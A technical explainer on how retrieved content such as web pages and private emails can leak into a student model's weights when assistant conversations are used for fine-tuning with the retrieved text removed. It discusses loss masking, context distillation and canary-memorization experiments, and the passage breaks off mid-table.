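# How retrieved content enters model weights when assistant conversations are reused as training data

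## What a search-enabled assistant reads, and what the training record keeps

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions using text fetched during the conversation, such as a web page, an email, a file or a database row. Companies also train language models on answers that assistants have written. If a training example keeps the answer but lacks the fetched text, training pushes the new model to produce from memory what the earlier model read. Facts can move from a web page into a model this way without anyone deciding to put them there. Researchers have studied parts of this process, mostly in controlled experiments. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the whole process in a deployed assistant, so much of what follows about real products is inference.

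### Weights and context

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context window. The *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They are shared by everyone who uses the model and normally stay fixed during use. The *context window* is the text the model has as input at that moment, which belongs to a single conversation and includes the instructions, the conversation so far and anything a tool has returned.

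*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the usual name for the practice of fetching text before answering. It distinguished "parametric" memory, held in the model's weights, from "non-parametric" memory, held outside them. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone. *Retrieved context* is text that a tool fetches and places in the model's input. Part of the outside store's appeal is that it can be changed without changing the model. The paper's experiments replaced the store to update what the model could answer as the world changed.

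### How an assistant answers from a page

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the fictional Harbour Museum closes on Thursdays. The museum changed its hours in March, after the model's training ended, so the weights contain at best the old closing time of 5 p.m. The assistant searches, receives the museum's visitor page with the new hours, and replies that the museum now closes at 8 p.m. on Thursdays.

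The model's instructions describe a search tool. To use it, the model writes a short structured request instead of an answer, with a query such as "Harbour Museum opening hours". The provider's software runs the search and puts the results into the context window, and the model uses them as it continues writing. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes this loop for Claude, which can repeat it several times before giving a final answer with citations. OpenAI lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page. A connected mailbox or file store works in much the same way, but supplies emails or files instead of web pages.

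The model's input can therefore be far longer than what the user sees. Anthropic's sample response to a question about Claude Shannon's date of birth lists 6,039 input tokens, including search results. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write code that filters the results so that only an excerpt reaches the context window.

According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. If other assistants behave similarly, conversations with retrieved text disproportionately involve facts that were missing or wrong in the weights.

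### What fine-tuning does with a stored conversation

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training of an already capable model on example conversations. The training program shows the model the start of a conversation, checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the stored reply, and adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, define the quantity that training reduces, the *loss*, as a sum with one term for each token of the reply. Written out, it is

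$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input (the instructions and the user's message), and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the assistant's reply. Each logarithm is of the probability the model gives one token, based on the input and the reply tokens before it. If the model gives the token "8" a probability of 0.9 where the closing time belongs, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6, and training adjusts the weights much more.

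The sum runs over the reply only. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the input still affects both the predictions and the weight updates, because its content remains available to the model. This input, x, is whatever the training file holds, and it may differ from what the first model had as input when it wrote the reply.

A *loss mask* excludes chosen tokens from the loss while leaving them visible as input. Masking is a setting whose default varies. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of the fine-tuning library TRL, computes the loss on every token of a stored conversation unless the developer turns on an option that limits it to the assistant's messages. For prompt-and-completion pairs, the same tool computes the loss only on the completion by default.

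### One exchange, four records

The museum conversation could enter training in any of the forms below. The *teacher* is the model that wrote the answer, and the *student* is the model that trains on it. They may be versions of the same model. An *intact record* contains the retrieved context, while a *stripped record* keeps the question and answer without it.

| Training record | Text in the record | Tokens that count in the loss | Where the answer's "8 p.m." can come from |
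|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, all tokens trained | Question, search request, museum page, answer | All of them | The page |
| Intact, page masked | Question, search request, museum page, answer | Search request and answer | The page |
| Stripped | Question and answer | Answer | The weights |
| Bought through an API | Question and answer, perhaps with a link | Answer | The weights |

When the student trains on every token, it can copy the closing time from the page when it gets to the answer. But it also has to predict the page itself from only the question and the search request, so the museum's text can enter the weights like any other training document. Developers of search agents tend to avoid this, for reasons that have little to do with confidentiality. According to *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), training on retrieved tokens is counterproductive because it encourages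 a model to generate outside content instead of learning when and how to search. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns of a hallucination problem in which the model invents a tool's output instead of calling the tool.

The usual remedy is to mask the page. In Verma's scheme, the assistant's reasoning, tool calls and final answer count in the loss, while tool results and user messages do not. *Search-R1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models to use a search engine, compared runs with and without masking of retrieved tokens and found that masking made training more stable and improved results. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, applied the same rule during pretraining, so that a model could use a search result to predict the text after it without being trained directly to reproduce it. A student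 can learn from a masked museum record to look up the hours and report them, which still works when the museum changes its hours again.

Deleting the page and the search request from the record leaves the answer unchanged, token for token, but nothing in the input then favours 8 p.m. over 5 p.m., and the loss on that token can fall only if the weights supply the closing time. Unless the answer mentions the museum's website, a reader also cannot tell whether the assistant looked up the time or guessed it correctly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of training responses to time-sensitive prompts. The audit removed responses in which the model had guessed instead of admitting that it lacked current knowledge or a tool, because such examples could encourage hallucination. An auditor applying that rule would probably mistake a sourced answer for a guess if the search and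 its results were missing from the record.

The record bought through an *API*, a paid interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's model, may produce the same loss as the stripped one. But a company that stripped its own records may still have the museum page in another database and could put it back. A buyer who received only an answer and a link would have to fetch the page again, and the museum may have edited it by then.

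### Three routes into a training set

The most direct route is through **production logs**. A provider stores conversations from its own assistant, selects some of them (those that users rated well, for instance) and trains a later version of the model on them. The retrieved text could be missing from the training data because the log holds only what appeared on the user's screen, or because a licence or privacy rule forbids keeping the rest. A developer might also remove it to shorten the examples. TRL by default cuts each example to its first 1,024 tokens, so a long museum page would leave no room for the answer that follows it. The developer could raise the limit, but dropping the page takes less compute. How often any of this happens depends on each provider's logging and training policies, which outsiders can see only in part. Logs are also the route most likely to include private material,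 since users connect assistants to their own mail and files.

A developer can also create **synthetic data from a search-enabled teacher** by having a strong model answer a set of prompts with search switched on, then train a student model on the output. The developer usually controls the whole trace and can keep the record intact. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues), which covers studies available up to August 2026, describes the standard form of such training, in which the teacher's observations stay in the input and loss masks select the targets. Retrieved pages can still be lost when the traces are converted into training examples. Hugging Face's documentation includes a sample script that copies a dataset's question, reasoning and response into a prompt and a completion and removes the original columns. That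 is harmless for the medical reasoning data in the example, but someone who adapted the script to search traces would lose the retrieved pages unless they added the tool messages, which the library supports.

The remaining route is **distillation from a browsing-enabled API**, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that belongs to somebody else. Luo and colleagues note that distillation is accessible because it needs only generated text. A closed teacher answers a set of instructions, and the student learns from the responses. If the teacher browses, its answers include facts from pages that the customer may never see. OpenAI's web search returns the answer with cited links, while Anthropic's returns encrypted page content with short readable quotations. Text from a customer's own files can also be missing from the record, because OpenAI includes file-search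 results only when the customer requests them.

### Accidental internalization and context distillation

*Accidental internalization* is the unplanned move of retrieved content into a student's parametric knowledge through training on its teacher's answers. The word "accidental" refers to the developer's purpose. The developer wanted the museum exchange for its helpful tone or its clear reply, and the closing time came along with it. The mechanism itself is well known, because researchers use it deliberately under the name *context distillation*: they train a student without a context to behave like a teacher that has it. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) defines the objective as

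$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}}(\theta; x, c) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where c is the extra context, which may be a document, θ₀ stands for the teacher's weights, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. With the museum page as c, this describes a stripped record closely. Ordinary fine-tuning just works from one written answer where the formula uses the teacher's full set of probabilities.

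The early uses had little to do with facts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an attempt to make a model behave as if a 4,600-word prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless were always present. Researchers stored a prompted model's 50 most probable next tokens at each position and trained models to match them without the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) sets out a general framework in which teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their input. The developer supplies the tasks, separate input templates for teacher and student, and a rule for extracting the answer. In the accidental case, a log format or conversion script determines the student's template, rather than the developer.

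Later work does aim to add knowledge. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes this goal from earlier efforts to absorb a fixed prompt, a persona or a reasoning process. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) names fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs drawn from a set of documents as the simplest way to put those documents into a model. Such pairs have the same format as stripped records. However, Han, He and colleagues (2026) report only a small gain in *From Lookups to Lessons*, even with a system built for the purpose. They had a model read retrieved Wikipedia passages as teacher and trained an added memory of about 1.5 billion parameters to reproduce the benefit without the passages. The average score on five question-answering datasets, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 32.83% to 34.48%.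 Because the model itself was frozen and the memory was attached to it, this result is weak evidence of how firmly an ordinary student would learn one closing time.

Deliberate transfer can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, gave models written guidance for household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles, collected their successful runs, and fine-tuned the same models on those runs with the guidance either kept in the record or dropped. They then tested every model without the guidance. Dropping it from the training record raised success by 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points over keeping it, which suggests that more of the procedure had reached the weights. But the models trained without the guidance in the record also cited the missing guidance in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, against at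 most 2.2% for models trained with it. The guidance was procedural advice rather than facts from the web, so these percentages do not apply to search answers about facts such as museum hours. A model trained on search answers with the retrieved pages removed might similarly learn to write "according to the museum's website" without having opened it.

This transfer affects people who never agreed to it and developers who believed they had prevented it. An email that an assistant read for one user, or an article it was licensed to quote but not to train on, could resurface in an answer to somebody else. Assistants look up facts that change often, so the student may keep giving 8 p.m. as the museum's closing time long after it has gone back to 5 p.m. Many developers keep knowledge outside the model because, as Ponkshe and colleagues observe, weights have limited capacity and go out of date,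 while an external source can be changed without retraining. These developers expect that correcting or deleting a document will also correct or remove that information in the assistant's answers. But once a student has trained on stripped answers, a copy of the document's contents may remain in the weights even after the document is deleted.

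## Why removing the retrieved text changes what a model learns

Training scores the answer with the same formula whether the record includes the retrieved text or has had it removed. The results differ a great deal because the student starts from different probabilities and has different ways to raise them. A little mathematics can show which facts this pressure should move into the weights and which it should blur together.

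### The loss on one token

Take the token "8" in the answer that the Harbour Museum closes at 8 p.m. on Thursdays. Let x be the question, c the museum's page, and y with the subscript <t the part of the answer before the "8". The loss on that token is

$$\ell_{\text{intact}} = -\log p_\theta(8\mid x, c, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{stripped}} = -\log p_\theta(8\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student gives "8" a probability of 0.98 with the page in its input, but only 0.0001 without it, because its weights still favour 5 p.m. The loss is then about 0.02 nats with the page and about 9.2 without it. (A nat is the unit of loss that natural logarithms produce.)

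Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score called a *logit* for every possible token. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Differentiating the loss with respect to the logits z shows which way training pushes each one:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{8}} = 1 - p_\theta(8) \qquad\qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{j}} = -p_\theta(j)\ \text{ for every other token } j$$

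Training pushes the correct token up by one minus its probability and every other token down by its own probability. If the student gave "5" a probability of 0.9, training on the stripped record pushes "5" down by 0.9 and "8" up by almost 1. Training on the intact record barely moves either token.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss (nats) | Upward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
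| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

The push never exceeds 1, so a student that almost never gives the right answer is corrected only slightly more than one that gives it a tenth of the time. But the push also stays near 1 until the student has learned a good deal, and each further record containing the same fact applies it again.

Training can change a logit only by changing weights, and which weights matter depends on the input. When the retrieved page is in the input, the student can raise the logit for "8" by getting better at finding a closing time and copying it, which it already does well. Without the page, training has to make the weights associate "8" with the museum's name, the day and the first few words of the answer.

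Removing the page barely changes the loss on most of the answer, because a student can predict the words "The Harbour Museum closes at" about equally well with or without it. Nearly all of the difference in loss comes from the one token that the teacher took from the page.

### Context distillation without the intent

The teacher could have worded its answer differently, and now and then it would have misread the page. To cover everything it might have written, let q(y | x, c) be the probability that the teacher, with the page in its input, writes the answer y. The student's average loss over those answers splits into two parts:

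$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H\big(q(\cdot\mid x,c)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy H measures the teacher's uncertainty about what to write. It does not depend on the student's weights, so training can reduce only the divergence from the teacher, which has the page, to the student, which lacks it. That divergence is the context distillation objective. For example, suppose "8" and "5" are the only options, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 while the student gives them 0.0001 and 0.9999. The average loss is 9.03 nats, of which 0.10 is entropy and 8.93 is divergence.

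The equivalence is general. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, note that minimizing this "forward" divergence amounts to standard supervised learning on the teacher's samples. A developer who drops the page to save space is therefore minimizing the same quantity as a researcher who drops it to teach the model its contents. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* states this objective for a document and a question about it, but could not apply it directly because its documents had no matching questions. A search-enabled assistant routinely produces such pairs of documents and questions.

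Training on stripped records is a crude form of the method. *Learning by Distilling Context* calls fine-tuning on one sampled answer naive, partly because it makes the gradients noisy, and instead approximates the teacher's probabilities with 100 sampled tokens. For a closing time the noise is probably small, because a teacher that gives one hour a probability of 0.98 writes that hour almost every time. If a developer keeps only the answers that users rated well, q describes those answers, and the student learns from a somewhat different teacher than the one that was deployed.

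There is also an on-policy version, in which the student writes the practice answers. In the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student answers without the context, a teacher with the context scores each token, and training minimizes the reverse divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

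The reverse divergence weights each token by the student's own probability, so it does little to teach a fact the student would almost never write. In the two-option example, the push on "8" falls from 0.98 to about 0.001. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in *LEAF-OPD* when they trained models to withhold facts, using a teacher whose guidance faded after the first few tokens. The overlap between Llama2-7B's replies and the forbidden answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped to 0.04 with the forward divergence but stayed at 0.74 with the reverse. Accidental internalization uses the forward divergence, because the on-policy version needs a teacher that still has the context during training.

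### What the best possible student would learn

The same question can turn up in many records with different retrieved text behind each answer. The student's input is identical every time, so its probabilities have to be identical too. The best it can do is a compromise, which Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, work out exactly. For a given question, the student's average loss depends on the teacher only through the teacher's average answer, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal that average:

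$$p^*(a\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,q(a\mid x,c)$$

P(c | x) is how often the teacher had context c when answering question x in the training data. The divergence that remains, which further training cannot remove, equals the mutual information between the answer and the context, or how much the answer reveals about the text the teacher had read. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of such methods, connects this to an "imitation gap" in earlier work, where a learner trained by imitation averages over whatever it cannot observe.

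Suppose the museum has also moved its opening time from 9:00 to 10:00, and users ask when it opens in four stored conversations, three of them from before the change. If the teacher was certain each time, the optimal student gives 9:00 a probability of 0.75 and 10:00 a probability of 0.25, leaving a loss of 0.56 nats. The student splits its probability this way even though each of the teacher's answers was correct when given. If it always writes its most probable answer, it will always give the old time. The student's probabilities are an average of the teacher's, weighted by how often people asked, so if a question was popular before a change, the old answer can remain the most probable for a long time. A date in the instructions would let the student separate the two periods, if the stored record keeps it.

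The on-policy objective would favor the majority answer more strongly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flux-OPD* that the reverse divergence targets a normalized geometric mean of the teacher's distributions instead of the ordinary average. If the teacher gave each of the four answers a probability of 0.98 and the alternative 0.02, the probability of 9:00 would be 0.74 under the ordinary average and 0.875 under the geometric mean.

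A student cannot learn which private fact belongs to which user when the question contains nothing to identify the person asking. Suppose 1,000 users have connected their mailboxes and each asks, "What is my booking reference?" The teacher finds a different six-character code in every mailbox. The optimal student gives each of the 1,000 codes a probability of 0.001.

Averaging protects the codes only partially, and does not by itself keep them out of the weights. There are about 2.2 billion possible codes of six letters and digits, and this student has narrowed them to the 1,000 real ones. If a stranger asked it the same question, it would answer with somebody's actual booking reference. A real student may never get close to this optimum on codes it sees only once each.

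### Cues that single out one source

The average is over the contexts that could have accompanied the student's input. If the question is "What is Marta Ruiz's booking reference?", only one email fits, so there is nothing to average. The same is true of a question about the Harbour Museum's closing time, at least until that time changes. Hossain and colleagues qualify their result by noting that where the visible question determines the hidden text, a capable enough student could in principle infer something about that text from the question.

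The cue can also come from the earlier part of the answer, which the teacher wrote after reading the context. Those tokens shift the weights in the average by Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ P(c\mid x)\,q(y_{<t}\mid x,c)$$

Suppose one of the 1,000 answers begins, "Your flight to Tromsø leaves on 14 May, and the reference is". If only one mailbox could have led to that opening, the weight on that mailbox rises from 0.001 to nearly 1, and the student can learn to complete the sentence with the right code. If the reply were only the code, there would be no earlier words to identify the mailbox. Assistants often restate details before they get to the point, which helps the user but probably also makes it easier for a student to link a private fact to its owner.

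A small proof in *PAST* (2026) shows how much depends on who wrote the earlier tokens. A response there is a string of zeros and ones, and it passes if all its digits match. The student produces random digits. The teacher is given a random digit that is hidden from the student and repeats it throughout, so it always passes. When training applies the teacher's advice to strings the student wrote, the advice at every position averages half zero and half one. The student already produces digits in that proportion, so it learns nothing. Training on the teacher's strings, with the hidden digit removed from the record, would turn out differently. Every digit in those strings matches the first, so the student would learn to repeat its first digit and pass every time, though it still could not guess the hidden digit.

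A model can also learn to rely on cues other than names. In an experiment reported in *Learning by Distilling Context*, the teacher saw full instructions for four classification tasks, while the student saw numbers in place of the instructions. When each number appeared with only one kind of text during training, the student mostly ignored the number and relied on the text. Its accuracy was 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. When training mixed all kinds of text with all the numbers, accuracy with a wrong number fell to 16%. A student trained on search answers with the retrieved text removed could likewise learn to rely on a topic, a language or a turn of phrase that happens to go with one source.

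### Rules that disappear during training

If this account is right, the student should learn little of the retrieved text's content while the text stays in the input under a loss mask, and should absorb it when the text is removed and the loss rises as a result. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) tested almost exactly this in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*. In context-enhanced learning, helpful text is included in the student's input, excluded from the loss and gradually removed, so a single training run moves from records with the text intact but masked to records without it.

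The researchers invented a translation task so that no model could have been trained on it before. A string of letters goes through five steps, each of which shifts the letters by one place and then replaces every pair with another pair, following a "phrasebook" of 64 or 100 rules. The student model has to give the final string without writing out the intermediate ones. The researchers first trained Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, on at least 300,000 random sets of phrasebooks, with one example each, until it could translate using any phrasebooks in its input. Then they fixed a single set, trained the model on between 10,000 and a million strings, and tested it without any phrasebooks.

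The best schedule removed rules at random, at a rate that rose from 0% to 100% over the first 60% of training. It needed about a tenth as many examples as training without any phrasebooks. Removing a constant 20% of the rules also worked. Those models could translate perfectly with every rule missing, although they had never trained that way. Models that always had every rule they needed did not learn to translate without them. Incorrect phrasebooks did not help either.

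In the most informative runs, the phrasebook text included extra rules that no training string required. These rules were as visible as the others and were removed as often, but removing them didn't raise the model's loss. The models performed at chance on new strings that required these rules, so they had internalized only the rules whose removal raised the loss.

In the museum example, this suggests that a student will learn the closing time from a stripped answer but nothing about the café menu further down the page, unless another answer drew on it. It also suggests that the retrieved text need not be removed from the whole training file, since losing a fifth of the rules was enough. The comparison is limited because each useful rule appeared many times in those training strings, whereas a closing time might appear in one conversation out of millions.

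Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could recite the phrasebooks. When they gave it the first half of a written rule, it never completed one from the first four phrasebooks correctly, and it did no better than guessing on the fifth. The model could use the rules to translate without being able to write them out. Search answers with the retrieved text removed are different, because the closing time is itself a token that training scores. A student may well be able to state the closing time, though this training doesn't particularly teach it to reproduce the page's wording.

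Removing context gradually seems to help because it keeps the gradient accurate. In a simplified model of the task, the gradient usually pointed to a missing rule while the other rules were still present, but it became less reliable as more rules were removed. Stripping a conversation record removes all the retrieved text at once. This should matter little for a single looked-up fact, but it may make an answer that the teacher pieced together from several pages much harder to learn from.

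### What the derivation leaves out

The averaging result describes where training would end with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible student model. Actual training uses small batches of records, and each record moves the student towards its own answer. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) split the gradient from a single record into a component towards the average and a deviation specific to the hidden text. The deviations average to zero, but they need not cancel out during training.

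They trained a model on visual reasoning problems, using a teacher with access to worked solutions that the student model lacked. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" it could not see. Leakage was worst when they reduced the teacher's advice to its single most probable token, the variant closest to training on a written answer. They argue that the deviations taught the model to link particular questions to their hidden solutions. The evidence fits this explanation but does not show those links directly. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) do find traces of individual records. They could often tell whether a given reference answer had been among those shown only to the teacher, with a mean score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing.

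Two people who want the museum's opening time rarely type the same sentence, so a student with spare capacity can learn a separate answer for each wording instead of averaging the answers. It might learn 9:00 for one phrasing and 10:00 for another, which would take its training loss below the 0.56 nats that averaging would leave. These associations may be useless for a question phrased in a third way. A smaller student, or one with much else to learn, might keep only the average or nothing.

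The size of a record's gradient is a poor guide to how much that record changes the student model. The change also depends on the learning rate, the number of times the record is repeated and the effect of other records on the same weights, so measuring it requires experiments with planted secrets.

A student can also lower the loss without storing the fact. It could learn from many such answers that museums with late openings tend to close at a round hour in the evening, and that a good reply names one without hedging. If that raised the probability of "8" from 0.0001 to 0.1, the loss would fall from 9.2 nats to 2.3, three quarters of the way to zero. The student would have become better at inventing plausible closing times without storing anything about the Harbour Museum in its weights.

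Finally, training on stripped records does not constrain how the student behaves when retrieved text is present again. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained students on-policy to work without system prompts, game hints or general advice on mathematics, then gave them the same text again. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 configurations, and the students often failed on problems they had just solved without the text. Averaging over different contexts cannot explain this, since each task had one fixed context. A student trained on stripped search answers will often be given a search tool, and nothing in the loss determines whether it will then use the closing time on the museum's current page or the one it learned in training.

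## Experiments with planted secrets, shown or hidden during training

According to the loss argument, a model will memorize a fact if its training input lacks it, but not if the input supplies it. In October 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues published the closest controlled test of this. They fine-tuned models on replies that contained invented secrets, and varied whether each secret also appeared in the model's input. When it did, the models learned to copy the secret and could not recall it later, even after hundreds of repetitions. In the main experiments, models memorized secrets missing from the input within 4 to 32 repetitions.

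The researchers made up the secrets and inserted them into the replies. No model in this study searched for anything, so the study leaves out most of what happens in a search-enabled assistant. But the design let the researchers know exactly what each record contained and how often the model had trained on it.

### Codes in emails, bank queries and screenshots

A *canary* is an invented secret that researchers plant in training data to measure how well it can be recovered later. In the simplest experiment, a model learns to turn rough emails into polished ones. Each canary is a four-digit code, such as 2893, that belongs to a fictitious sender, such as Noel Adler, and appears at the end of the polished version of that sender's email. The code is always in the reply, so it counts toward the loss.

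The researchers varied only the input. A *visible* input contains the code, a *redacted* input has a placeholder in place of the code, and an *encoded* input has a transformed version, such as a binary number. The loss excludes the input in every case, so a visible input corresponds to an intact record with the page masked, and a redacted input corresponds to a stripped record.

After training, the researchers gave the model the same email with the code hidden, so that a correct answer had to come from the weights. They also replaced the code with a different one to test whether the model would copy the new code from the email or write the old one from memory.

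Most models can already rewrite emails, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tasks that fine-tuning improves. One task used Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions that the model sorts by purpose. Its canaries added a made-up customer name and a four-digit reference. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 56.1% to 93.1% on this task after ordinary fine-tuning. Another task used TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about financial tables. Models that also process images had to locate buttons and fields in screenshots. In the canaries for this task, the model was told to type a code, such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, that was either visible or covered in the image.

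### Exposure

A model can fail to write a code and still have learned something about it. *Exposure* is a score that detects such partial learning. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced it in a study of how neural networks memorize rare details unrelated to their task, often while they are still getting better at the task. To compute it, researchers have the model score every candidate secret by its probability and find the rank r of the true one:

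$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r$$

Here |𝒴| is the number of candidates. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so a code that ranks first has the maximum exposure, log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 1 = 13.29. Exposure drops by one point each time the rank doubles, so a code in second place scores 12.29, one in 100th place 6.64, and one in 5,000th place 1.

A model that has never trained on a code should rank it near the middle on average, so a median of about 1 means the model has learned nothing about the codes. GPT-OSS-20B had a median of 0.98 for the Banking77 codes when it trained without them.

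Exposure measures rank, so a maximum score does not guarantee that the model will write the code. The screenshot codes have about 8.8 trillion possible values, too many to score, so the researchers ranked each true code against 19,999 decoys. The maximum exposure in this test is 14.29, which shows that the true code ranked above all the decoys but not necessarily above every other possible code.

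### Copying and remembering

The table gives the median exposure with the code hidden at test time.

| Task and model | Code visible in training | Code redacted in training | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 appearances | 13.29 |
| Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 appearances | 13.29 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 appearances | 14.29 |

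In the TAT-QA runs with 512 appearances, canaries made up about 62% of all training examples. The model was trained to write each code 512 times, yet it ranked the code no better than chance when the input didn't contain it. It had learned to copy the code from the input. When the researchers substituted a new code there, the TAT-QA and Banking77 models always wrote the new one, and the screenshot model did so in 91.2% of tests.

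The emails gave the same result. After 64 appearances of each code, every model trained on redacted inputs wrote all 64 codes from memory, and every model trained on visible inputs wrote none. This held for four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models.

This suggests that a student can train on hundreds of intact records about the Harbour Museum's closing time without learning the time, provided a loss mask covers the page.

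A four-digit code is a better test of memorization than a closing time, however, because nothing a model learned earlier favours 2893 over 2894. A student may already believe that the museum closes at 5 p.m. and have to unlearn that, or could guess the right time without having memorized it, since only a few closing times are plausible. The instructions in the redacted email condition also told the model that the code was missing from the input and that it should write the code anyway, whereas a stripped museum record contains only a question and an answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw conclusions about trends and comparisons from their results, but decline to estimate how often models memorize natural records.

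### When the record keeps part of the information

A training record may lose the retrieved page but keep a link, a search snippet or the user's summary. The encoded inputs are the nearest equivalent in the study, since they contain the secret in a form the model has to decode.

One encoding wrote the four digits as a 14-bit binary number. Another added each digit after the first to the digit before it, kept only the last digit of each sum, and wrote the results as fruit, so 2893 became "cherry apple kiwi cherry". Exposure after training on encoded codes generally fell between the results for visible and redacted codes. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had seen each screenshot code four times, median exposure was 1.2 when the image showed the code itself, 1.7 when each character had its own fruit, 6.2 for binary, 6.9 for the chained fruit code and 14.3 when the code was covered.

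Combining simple operations had a similar effect. Reversing blocks of characters left exposure between 1.2 and 1.9, and shifting every letter and digit forward by four places raised it to 3.05. Reversing all eight characters and then shifting them raised it to 8.76. Models apparently memorize more when the answer is harder to derive from the input, though the researchers found no single measure of difficulty that explains all the results.

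Difficulty also depends on the model. After 128 appearances in binary, median exposure was 14.29 for InternVL3-8B but only 2.71 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The researchers conjecture that more capable models learn to rely more on the encoded text and less on what surrounds it. They also suggest that if a model can already perform a transformation, training on the transformed input may work almost like training on the visible secret.

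By that reasoning, a paraphrase should protect against memorization nearly as well as the original page. Any current model can turn "open until 20:00" into "8 p.m.", so a student trained on a record that keeps that phrase should memorize little about the time. The student may memorize more if the record keeps only a table of seasonal hours that must be combined with the date. A snippet that omits the closing time should have the same effect as redacting the page. These are extrapolations, because the study did not test natural paraphrases.

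After the encoded emails had appeared 64 times in training, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gave the right code for all 64 binary strings. When a familiar string appeared in another sender's email, the models usually still gave the string's code (58 and 53 times out of 64, respectively). But they failed on all 256 new strings, so they had mostly memorized which code went with which string instead of learning to convert binary numbers. The hidden-code test misses this kind of memory, because the models recovered none of the codes when the string was hidden.

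A student trained on answers that keep their links could similarly associate 8 p.m. with the museum's web address. Questions about the museum that omit the address might then wrongly suggest that the student had learned nothing.

### Repetition and timing

With redacted inputs, more appearances raised exposure until it reached the maximum. On Banking77, median exposure was 3.95 after 4 appearances, 8.90 after 8 and 13.29 after 16. The models needed more appearances to recall codes reliably than to rank them highly. After 8 appearances, the four screenshot models ranked 28.2% to 99.5% of the codes first but wrote only 0% to 63.9% of them exactly. After 32 appearances, they ranked every code first and wrote at least 96.3% exactly.

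Training often goes through the same data more than once, so the model sees each fact repeatedly. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that memorization rose sharply during the first few passes, often well before the models reached their best performance on the task. A developer who stops training at the best score may therefore be too late to prevent much of the memorization.

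The timing of the appearances also matters, but whether early or late appearances have more effect depends on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the model Banking77 canaries eight times each in the first, middle or last fifth of training, using either a constant learning rate or one that decayed almost to zero along a cosine curve.

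| Learning rate | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
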